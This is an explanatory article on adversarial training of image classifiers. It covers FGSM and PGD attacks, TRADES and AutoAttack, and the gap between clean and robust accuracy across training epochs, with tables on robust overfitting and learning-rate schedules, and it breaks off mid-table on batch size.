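# Clean and robust accuracy during adversarial training: learning curves, schedules and warm-up

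## What adversarial training optimises and how the two accuracies are measured

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to be harder to fool. An attacker fools the classifier by changing an image so slightly that a person would still name it correctly. During adversarial training, an attack algorithm makes such changes to the training images, looking for those that most raise the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the right category a low probability. The network then learns from the altered images.

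Researchers judge the trained network by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a fixed limit, and it is usually much lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the accuracies of 98 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all built for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Researchers have recorded both accuracies throughout training to try to find out when this gap opens.

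### From adversarial examples to adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network make a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such inputs exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n pixel values by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each shift is too small to see, but the change in the sum grows with the number of pixel values, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

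The same reasoning gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its true category, f the network and ℓ the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases it. In 2014 experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. After training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM loss, a larger network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and his co-authors also noticed that the error on clean held-out images had levelled off while the error on attacked ones had not, and they used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop training.

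In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. They replaced half of every training batch with images from a one-step attack. At a perturbation size of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the network correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images, compared with 77.6% of clean images. An attack that took many small steps reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so the network's robustness extended little beyond the kind of attack it had trained on.

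### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the multi-step attack inside training and stated what such training should optimise. For a training set of images xᵢ with categories yᵢ, and a network with weights θ, the objective is:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The inner step simulates an attack by searching, for each image, for the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss. The constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε prevents any pixel value from changing by more than ε. The outer step updates the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value move up or down by at most eight levels on the 0–255 scale.

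This objective has no separate term for clean images, but minimising it still helps with them. Because δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, the worst-case loss on an image is at least as large as its clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

In practice, the algorithm attacks each batch of images using the current weights, then holds the altered images fixed while it takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step reduces the whole objective if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and his co-authors acknowledged. They relied instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily.

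### One PGD attack, step by step

The standard way to carry out the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δₜ), y)), −ε, +ε )

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten attack steps of size α = 2/255 at ε = 8/255. With these settings, a pixel with a brightness of 100 out of 255 in a photograph of a ship can change by up to 2 levels per step and must stay between 92 and 108.

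1. The random start adds, say, 3 levels, so the value becomes 103.
2. The gradient at that altered image indicates that a higher value would raise the loss. The attack adds 2, and the total change is now +5.
3. The next step takes it to +7.
4. A further step would take it to +9, which is outside the limit. The projection (the "clip" in the formula) cuts it back to +8, and the value is 108.
5. If the sign of the gradient later flips, the change drops to +6, and so on until the tenth step.

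All 3,072 values move in this way at once, each with its own sign. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step because the most harmful direction changes with the image. A second clip keeps each value between 0 and 255. Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, more than the 16 levels between −8 and +8, so a value that starts at one edge of the permitted range can reach the other.

Training against a ten-step attack is slow because each weight update needs ten gradient calculations for the attack before the one that changes the weights. FGSM amounts to a single full-size step, so training with it is much faster, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

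To test whether PGD finds a perturbation close to the worst one, Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the group conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Later tests showed that PGD cannot always be relied on to find a near-worst perturbation.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different loss, TRADES, that gives clean images a term of their own:

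ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on the perturbed version, whether or not the answer is right. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%. On the easier MNIST digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

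### Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation, including no change at all. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. Zhang and his co-authors expressed this in terms of errors, with robust error equal to clean error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. It is called boundary error because these images lie on the correct side of the network's decision boundary but within ε of it.

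*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose errors under attack can be divided into clean error and boundary error. The network correctly classified 8,252 of the 10,000 clean test images, and 4,851 of these remained correctly classified under a strong set of attacks. The 3,401 that did not make up the boundary error, 34.01%. The network misclassified the other 1,748 images even without an attack.

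A useful baseline is a network that gives every image the same answer, which no perturbation can change. The CIFAR-10 test set holds 1,000 images from each of ten categories, so a network that always answers "ship" has 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy and a boundary error of zero. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks that were too small against PGD, the networks ended up always predicting one category, although they could have learned an accurate classifier from clean images.

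A new network with random weights scores about 10% on clean images, and its robust accuracy is at or below that. If both curves start at 10%, clean accuracy will have gained at least as much as robust accuracy at every later point, whatever the network has learned, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The finding that clean accuracy rises faster therefore follows partly from how the two are defined. Experiments are needed to find out how large the gap becomes, when it widens, and whether robust accuracy stalls or falls while clean accuracy keeps rising.

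Kurakin and colleagues measured 88.7% accuracy on FGSM images and 76.6% on clean ones, which appears to break the rule that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. FGSM always changes the image, and it uses the true category to do so in a simple, predictable way, so the network had learned to identify the category from the perturbation. They named this effect label leaking, and it disappeared under multi-step attacks. This result is impossible if the evaluation also requires a correct answer on the unaltered image.

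### Why a weak attack misleads

Robust accuracy is defined by the worst perturbation, which generally can't be found with certainty for networks of this size. An attack misses some harmful perturbations, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Because the measured figure depends on the attack, it means little unless the attack is named. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group had 87.3% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

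The error can be much larger than that. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking, in which a defence appears strong because it hides the gradients the attack needs, although the harmful perturbations still exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, yet on one CIFAR-10 model this alone made PGD far more effective.

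Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The model from Rice's group fell from 58% to 53.42%. A defence by Kim and Wang fell from 57.23% to 34.22%, which moved it from above Mądry's older model (44.04%) to below it. In the most extreme case, a model with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% robust accuracy under one of the four attacks but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

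AutoAttack is slow, with up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries per image. Ten-step PGD takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training, and Rice and colleagues used it for their learning curves. However, it somewhat overestimates robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained scored 53.58% under ten-step PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The shape of a PGD curve is more reliable than its height, provided the overestimate stays about the same throughout training, which needs to be checked.

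### Epochs, learning rates and checkpoints

An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch consists of 391 weight updates. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and a schedule changes it over the course of training. Rice's group compared five:

| Schedule | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Step decay | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150, 200 epochs in all |
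| Multiple decay | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs, 500 epochs in all |
| Linear decay | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then constant for 50 |
| Cosine | from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs |
| Cyclic | from 0 up to 0.2 over the first two fifths of training, then back to 0 |

The cyclic schedule includes a warm-up because its learning rate starts near zero. Step decay is the common choice, used by 18 of the 21 CIFAR-10 methods whose settings Pang's group tabulated. Two of the 21 warmed up the learning rate, and two others warmed up the perturbation size.

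A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some point in training. Papers distinguish the best checkpoint from the final one because robust test accuracy can fall late in training while robust training accuracy still rises, which is called robust overfitting. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score slightly overstates the model's robust accuracy, since the test set has influenced the choice. Researchers can avoid this by using a validation set, made up of images kept out of training. Rice's group set aside 1,000 images and used the robust error on them to decide when to stop training. The network they chose had 53.1% robust test accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set.

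Curves from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same terms, because their training settings differ. The 21 methods ran for 30 to 300 epochs, and their weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, varied fivefold. Pang's group found that a slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points.

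## What recorded learning curves show

In a standard CIFAR-10 run, most of the gap between clean and robust accuracy opens within the first ten epochs. The gap widens again about a hundred epochs later, when robust accuracy falls and clean accuracy does not. Both changes appear in the training logs that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) published in their code repository, *robust overfitting*. The logs record clean and robust accuracy on the training and test images for every epoch, with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 as the attack.

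### One CIFAR-10 run, phase by phase

Most of the figures below come from one of the group's tuning runs, which trained a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs and at 0.008 afterwards. The group's standard schedule drops to 0.01 instead, and its best robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower. The last two rows come from similar runs. The epoch 150 row is from a twin run whose learning rate fell to 0.006. The epoch 200 row is from a ResNet-18 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), trained with the standard step decay and its second drop at epoch 150. The final column divides boundary error by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that the attack overturns.

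| Epoch | Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 35.6 | 17.9 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 24.0 | 37 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 71.9 | 45.9 | 26.1 | 36 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 74.1 | 46.8 | 27.3 | 37 |
| 101 | 0.008 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 35 |
| 106 (best) | 0.008 | 81.6 | 53.9 | 27.7 | 34 |
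| 118 | 0.008 | 83.2 | 51.5 | 31.7 | 38 |
| 150 (twin run) | 0.006 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 33.0 | 40 |
| 200 (Dong and colleagues) | 0.001 | 84.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 47 |

Clean and robust accuracy both climb steeply at first. After one epoch, the network classified 37.4% of clean test images correctly and 26.2% under attack. Nine epochs later, the figures were 65.1% and 41.1%. Boundary error more than doubled over those nine epochs, from 11.2 to 24.0 points, then rose only 3.3 points over the next 89. The share of correct answers that the attack overturned also rose early, from 30% to 37%, and then stayed about level until the learning rate dropped.

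From epoch 10 to epoch 100, progress was slow and noisy. Between epochs 89 and 90, clean accuracy jumped from 71.5% to 76.0% and robust accuracy from 44.9% to 47.4%, so a single epoch is a poor guide to the trend. Averages over ten epochs are steadier. Mean clean accuracy rose from 72.4% in epochs 41–50 to 74.7% in epochs 91–100, while mean robust accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 46.4%. In epoch 99 the network classified 46.9% of attacked training images correctly, almost the same as on attacked test images, so it was not yet overfitting to the attacked training images.

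When the learning rate then dropped, robust accuracy rose more in one epoch than in the previous 90, from 46.2% at epoch 100 to 52.0% at epoch 101. Clean accuracy rose from 73.5% to 80.3% in the same epoch. In another run, the group lowered the rate after epoch 60, and at epoch 61 clean accuracy rose by 6.4 points and robust accuracy by 4.5 points.

Robust test accuracy peaked at 53.9% in epoch 106 and fell to 51.5% by epoch 118. Robust training accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.9% between the drop in learning rate and epoch 118. In the twin run, the gap was wider by epoch 150, with robust accuracy at 67.0% on training images and 50.1% on test images.

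Results on clean and attacked test images differ more sharply in loss, which also reflects how confident the network is, than in accuracy. Between the twin run's best epoch and epoch 150, the loss rose from 1.23 to 1.45 on attacked test images and fell from 0.65 to 0.55 on clean versions of the same images.

### Two readings of "faster"

Whether clean accuracy "rises faster" depends on the unit. In percentage points per epoch, it does for most of training:

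| Epochs | Clean accuracy, points per epoch | Robust accuracy, points per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 10 to 50 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| 50 to 99 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 100 to 101 | +6.8 | +5.8 |
| 101 to 106 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 106 to 118 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The exception is the short period between the drop in learning rate and the peak in robust accuracy, when robust accuracy rose 1.9 points and clean accuracy rose 1.3. The 0.6-point difference is small enough to be noise.

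In the first 118 epochs of this run, clean accuracy peaked at 84.2% and robust accuracy at 53.9%. Comparing their gains in percentage points favours clean accuracy, which has further to climb. The last two columns of the next table therefore show how much of the climb from 10% to its own peak each curve has completed by a given epoch. The climb is measured from 10% because both curves start at about that level, which is a larger share of the lower peak and would otherwise favour robust accuracy.

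| Epoch | Clean, share of peak | Robust, share of peak | Clean, share of climb | Robust, share of climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 49% | 37% | 37% |
| 5 | 64% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 74% | 71% |
| 50 | 85% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| 99 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| 101 | 95% | 96% | 95% | 96% |

Measured this way, the two curves nearly coincide. Each makes 37% of its total gain in the first epoch and almost 60% in the first five. The clean curve then stays two or three percentage points further through its gain until the learning rate drops, when the difference disappears. So in this run the network approached its best clean accuracy and its best robust accuracy at about the same pace, and clean accuracy gained more points mainly because its maximum was much higher.

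The calculation assumes that the untrained network's robust accuracy is also 10%. If it is lower, robust accuracy made a larger share of its total gain in the first epoch than the table shows. The group's other tuning runs look much the same in their early epochs, but they used the same network and random seed, so they are close to repeats of a single experiment.

Clean accuracy clearly rises before robust accuracy in one artificial setting. Dong and colleagues gave every training image a random label, so a network could only memorise the labels. Under TRADES, accuracy on the clean training images began to rise within the first 25 epochs while accuracy on the attacked ones did not, though both eventually reached nearly 100%. Clean accuracy rose first because, early in training, the gradient of the clean-image term in the TRADES loss was much larger than that of the robustness term. Ordinary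 PGD training, which lacks a clean-image term, failed to fit the random labels.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues named the late fall in robust accuracy "robust overfitting". Their larger network was a Wide ResNet, which has more channels in each layer. At its best checkpoint, clean error was 13.9% and robust error was 43.2%, so boundary error was 43.2 − 13.9 = 29.3 points. By the end of training, clean error had fallen slightly to 13.4%, but robust error had risen to 51.4% and boundary error to 38.0 points.

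Of the 10,000 test images, the best checkpoint classified 8,610 correctly, and the attack caused it to misclassify 2,930 of those (34%). The final network classified 8,660 correctly, and the attack caused it to misclassify 3,800 of those (44%). After the extra epochs, the network classified 50 more clean images correctly but 820 fewer under attack, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have thought training was still going well.

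Dong and colleagues measured the best and final checkpoints of their ResNet-18 with several attacks, and robust accuracy fell between the two under all of them. PGD overestimates robust accuracy, so a fall measured with PGD alone could come from a change in how well PGD works on the network. Robust accuracy fell 7.7 points under ten-step PGD, from 52.64% to 44.92%, and 5.9 points under AutoAttack, from 47.74% to 41.84%. PGD's overestimate therefore shrank during training, from 4.9 points to 3.1, which makes the fall look somewhat larger on the PGD curve than it is. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, PGD instead understated the fall, which was 7.5 points under PGD and 8.4 under AutoAttack.

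Researchers can detect the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training by running PGD on a batch of training images. Robust overfitting, in contrast, occurs under the same attack that the network trained on, and only shows up on held-out images. It can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice's group chose a step size that prevented the catastrophic collapse in single-step training, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

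The obvious remedy is to keep the best checkpoint, which helped as much as several years of new methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which looked like a large improvement on plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from the best checkpoint of plain PGD training. The TRADES result also depended on stopping early. Its published code ended training one epoch after the first learning-rate drop, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. (Both papers chose checkpoints by their test scores.) In April 2020, according to the notes in *robust overfitting*, the early-stopped PGD model ranked first in the AutoAttack evaluation among defences that used no additional data.

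The group also tried the usual treatments for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image, ended training at 51.2% robust accuracy. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, ended at 50.9%. Early stopping with a validation set reached 53.1%, and its clean accuracy was about five points higher than mixup's. Cutout and mixup did reduce the late drop in robust accuracy, but their best checkpoints were at most about half a point better than the early-stopped one.

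Larger networks did better throughout but also overfitted. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The wider network still dropped 7 points from its best to its final accuracy, so early stopping is still needed.

### Other datasets and perturbation sizes

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on four datasets with two kinds of limit on the attacker. The ℓ∞ limit is the per-pixel one used so far. The ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

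| Dataset | Limit | Clean accuracy, best → final checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, best → final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 89.8 → 90.0 | 61.0 → 54.4 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 92.8 → 93.0 | 74.8 → 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 86.1 → 86.6 | 56.8 → 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 88.7 → 89.0 | 71.6 → 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 52.7 → 54.1 | 28.1 → 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 62.5 → 60.1 | 43.2 → 37.5 |
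| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 63.0 → 49.5 | 37.3 → 14.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 59.9 → 36.8 | 37.0 → 5.2 |

Robust accuracy fell in every row, by 1.2 to 31.8 points. Clean accuracy rose slightly in five of the eight rows, fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 with the ℓ2 limit, and fell heavily on ImageNet. In one further run, TRADES on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit, clean accuracy fell by 18.2 points and robust accuracy by only 4.6. The small-image PGD runs fit the common description of robust overfitting well, with clean accuracy holding steady while robust accuracy falls, but this pattern does not hold in general.

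The ImageNet results should be read with more caution than the rest. Rice's group continued training published models instead of starting from scratch, so the curves contain no early epochs. The curves are also very noisy. For the ℓ∞ model, clean error over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 14 points. Further training initially raised that model's robust accuracy from 33.6% to 37.3%, before the long decline.

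On SVHN, robust accuracy began to fall before any drop in the learning rate. With the ℓ2 limit, robust test error was already rising after epoch 9. The group had started SVHN training at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 value, and suggested that overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold and that this run started below it. Whatever the explanation, the CIFAR-10 peak just after epoch 100 is specific to that set-up, and following a rule such as "stop after the first decay" would have ended SVHN training far too late.

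Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found more severe robust overfitting at the larger values and only a mild effect at 2/255. Dong and colleagues had earlier seen none when ε was small. The two groups differ on whether the late fall in accuracy disappears at small ε or only shrinks, but they agree that it grows with ε. This fits with ordinary training, which amounts to adversarial training with ε = 0 and in which test accuracy usually does not get worse with further training.

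### Recent runs, extra data and the CIFAR-10 record

Plain adversarial training still produces the same curve. The ResNet-18 that Wei and colleagues trained for 200 epochs reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 108, close to the peak at epoch 106 in the 2020 log. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Wide ResNet on the same schedule and found that robust accuracy fell markedly after epoch 100, this time under twenty-step PGD.

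Newer methods flatten the decline. In the same experiments, Ye and colleagues ran adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which briefly shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction and calculates each update from the shifted weights. AWP substantially reduced the fall after epoch 100 and raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 53.4% to 56.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Their own method, ExGrad, combines the gradients from clean images, attacked images and perturbed weights, and usually ends up subtracting some of the clean gradient. One version stayed above AWP for most of the second half of training and reached 58.95% under PGD. But its best checkpoint scored 50.7% under AutoAttack, slightly below AWP's 51.1%. A higher PGD curve is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust than another, even when both networks trained on the same schedule.

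The rise need not be smooth either. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) reduced the computation needed for training by using an attack that reuses parts of its earlier calculations. The attack was imprecise early in training and became exact by epoch 200. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered as the attack improved and ended level with ordinary PGD training. With one setting, the best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of PGD training with under 30% of the computation. Robust accuracy early in training can therefore be a bad predictor of final robust accuracy.

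More training images change the late part of the curve. Rice's group added 500,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10, labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy no longer declined steadily, but it swung over a range of almost 10 points even after training error had levelled off. With the extra images, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without them, but the last five epochs averaged only 52.9%. Choosing a checkpoint mattered as much as before, now because of these swings. Part of the improvement may also come from the extra computation, since each epoch with the added images took twice as much computation.

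All of these networks are far from the best available. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey had 75.28% robust accuracy and a boundary error of 18.3 points, so an attack overturned about a fifth of its correct answers. An attack overturned a third of the correct answers of the 2020 Wide ResNet at its best checkpoint. Adversarial training therefore need not leave a large gap between clean and robust accuracy, and the curves of small networks trained on 50,000 images may be a poor guide to the strongest models.

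### Label noise and other explanations of the fall

Dong and colleagues attributed the late fall in robust accuracy to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which assign 100% probability to one category and zero to the rest. These labels are reasonable for a clean photograph of a truck, but some photographs lie close to the boundary between two categories, and an attack can make a truck in one of them look almost like a car. Full certainty is then the wrong target, and the label acts like noise in the data. In their account, the network first learns the images whose labels suit them and later memorises the difficult ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

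They offered two observations in support. Robust overfitting disappeared at small ε, where an attack cannot change an image enough to make its label unreasonable. The difficult images were also largely the same for different networks. When the group trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the images rather than from a particular training run. Neither observation shows that memorising these images causes the fall.

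The group tested this more directly by adding a penalty that pulls each prediction towards the average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image, which discourages the network from becoming certain about difficult images. Robust accuracy then fell by 1.0 point after its peak instead of 7.7, and the peak rose from 52.6% to 55.8%. Final clean accuracy was 2.0 points lower. Other methods had similar success, including one that averages the network's weights over training and softens the labels using another network's predictions. Dong and colleagues regard such methods as indirect solutions to the label problem, but it is possible that anything which slows memorisation helps, whether or not the labels are at fault.

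Experiments with labels that are actually wrong make the mechanism more plausible. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), researchers gave some training images random labels and let a network fit all of them. As the share of random labels grew, error under attack rose sharply while clean test error grew much more slowly. A likely reason is that each memorised mistake creates a small region around one image where the network answers wrongly. Few clean test images fall inside such a region, but an attacker who searches the neighbourhood of a test image can find one. This would produce the pattern in the late curves, where clean accuracy is almost unharmed and robust accuracy falls.

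*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) develops the same idea and concludes that robust overfitting is the early part of an epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again if training continues long enough. Rice and colleagues had found a double descent when they varied network width, but they considered it separate from robust overfitting because longer training made robust accuracy worse at every width. Their runs can't settle whether a second descent occurs with longer training, since it might begin only after they stopped. In practice, early stopping remains the safer choice unless the second descent takes test error below its first minimum.

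Wei and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the network losing features that several categories share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their account and the label-noise account predict much the same curve. Both also predict that softer labels and a smaller ε will reduce the fall, so observing either effect doesn't show which account is right.

Learning curves alone can't show whether lowering the learning rate damages robustness directly or only brings forward memorisation that would have happened anyway. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy starts to fall a few epochs after the learning rate drops, but the drop also lets the network fit its training images much more closely. On SVHN, robust accuracy fell without any drop in the learning rate. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the learning rate while keeping everything else the same.

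## Experiments on the learning rate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, varied only the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, in some runs for up to 1,000 epochs. Robust test accuracy levelled off and did not fall while the rate stayed at 0.1, but it began to fall soon after they lowered the rate, whichever epoch they chose for the drop. On CIFAR-10, then, long training causes robust overfitting only if the learning rate also comes down.

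The learning rate also affects how quickly accuracy rises and how high it peaks. A setting that speeds up training can lower the peak, and one that raises the peak can make the later fall in accuracy worse, so all three effects matter when interpreting the experiments below.

### Five schedules compared

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of their five schedules. Step decay reached the highest peak robust accuracy. Under the multiple, linear and cosine schedules, which lower the learning rate more gradually, robust accuracy rose more smoothly but peaked lower, and it still fell afterwards. They concluded that a single sudden drop in the learning rate gives the best peak. But the schedules differ in more than smoothness. Multiple decay, for example, took 500 epochs and never lowered the rate below 0.01.

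The cyclic schedule is the exception. Its best checkpoint came near the end of training, probably because it spends little time at low rates. When Wang's group repeated the linear and cosine runs, severe overfitting set in after epoch 130, by which time the linear schedule had reached a rate of 0.046 and the cosine schedule 0.027. The cyclic schedule peaks at 0.2 in epoch 80 and doesn't fall to 0.046 until about epoch 172, or to 0.027 until about epoch 184, which leaves few epochs for overfitting. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse. Anyone using this schedule therefore has to choose the number of epochs well, which is like planning early stopping in advance.

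### When to lower the rate, and how far

Rice's group then tuned step decay by changing one setting at a time. The default starts at a learning rate of 0.1, drops to 0.01 at epoch 100, and gives a best robust error of 46.7%.

| Setting changed | Value | Best robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch of the drop | 60 | 47.4 |
| | 70 | 47.3 |
| | 80 | 46.9 |
| | 90 | 47.3 |
| Starting rate | 0.06 | 47.4 |
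| | 0.08 | 46.7 |
| | 0.3 | 48.7 |
| | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Rate after the drop | 0.006 | 46.0 |
| | 0.008 | 46.1 |
| | 0.03 | 47.8 |
| | 0.05 | 49.3 |

The timing of the learning rate drop has little effect on peak accuracy. Lowering the rate at epoch 60 reduced the peak by 0.7 points but made the jump in accuracy happen 40 epochs earlier, a reasonable trade-off when computing time is limited. Drops at epochs 80, 90 and 100 gave errors of 46.9%, 47.3% and 46.7%, with no clear trend, so differences of about half a point are probably noise.

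Starting the learning rate at 0.5 raised the best robust error by 4.3 points, and dropping the rate only to 0.05 raised the error by 2.6 points. Dropping the rate further than usual, to 0.006, lowered the error by 0.7 points. This may be a real gain, since dropping it to 0.008 did almost as well. Robust overfitting still occurred in the tuned runs, so a lower best error did not lead to a better final checkpoint.

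### Warm-up, batch size and weight decay

Pang and colleagues tested settings that affect training from the first epoch. They trained each network for 110 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. They reported results for the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, not for the final network.

Learning-rate warm-up made almost no difference. The group raised the rate linearly from zero to 0.1 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. For a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.3%, 48.1% and 48.4%, compared with 48.5% without warm-up. For a Wide ResNet, it was 52.0%, 52.1% and 51.8%, compared with 52.2%. All six results are slightly below the baseline, but the three for each network share a single baseline run, so two slightly lucky baselines would be enough to produce the pattern. A small effect is also expected when the best checkpoint comes at least 80 epochs after warm-up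 ends. Warm-up may well change the early epochs, but accuracy at the best checkpoint doesn't measure that.

Batch size matters more, and its effect depends on the learning rate. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, and each update is less noisy because it averages the gradient over more images. A common rule is to scale the rate with the batch, so that twice as many images per update go with twice the rate. Pang's group trained with and without this scaling:

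| Batch size | Learning rate | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, robust (%) | Wide ResNet, clean (%) | Wide ResNet, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 54.7 |
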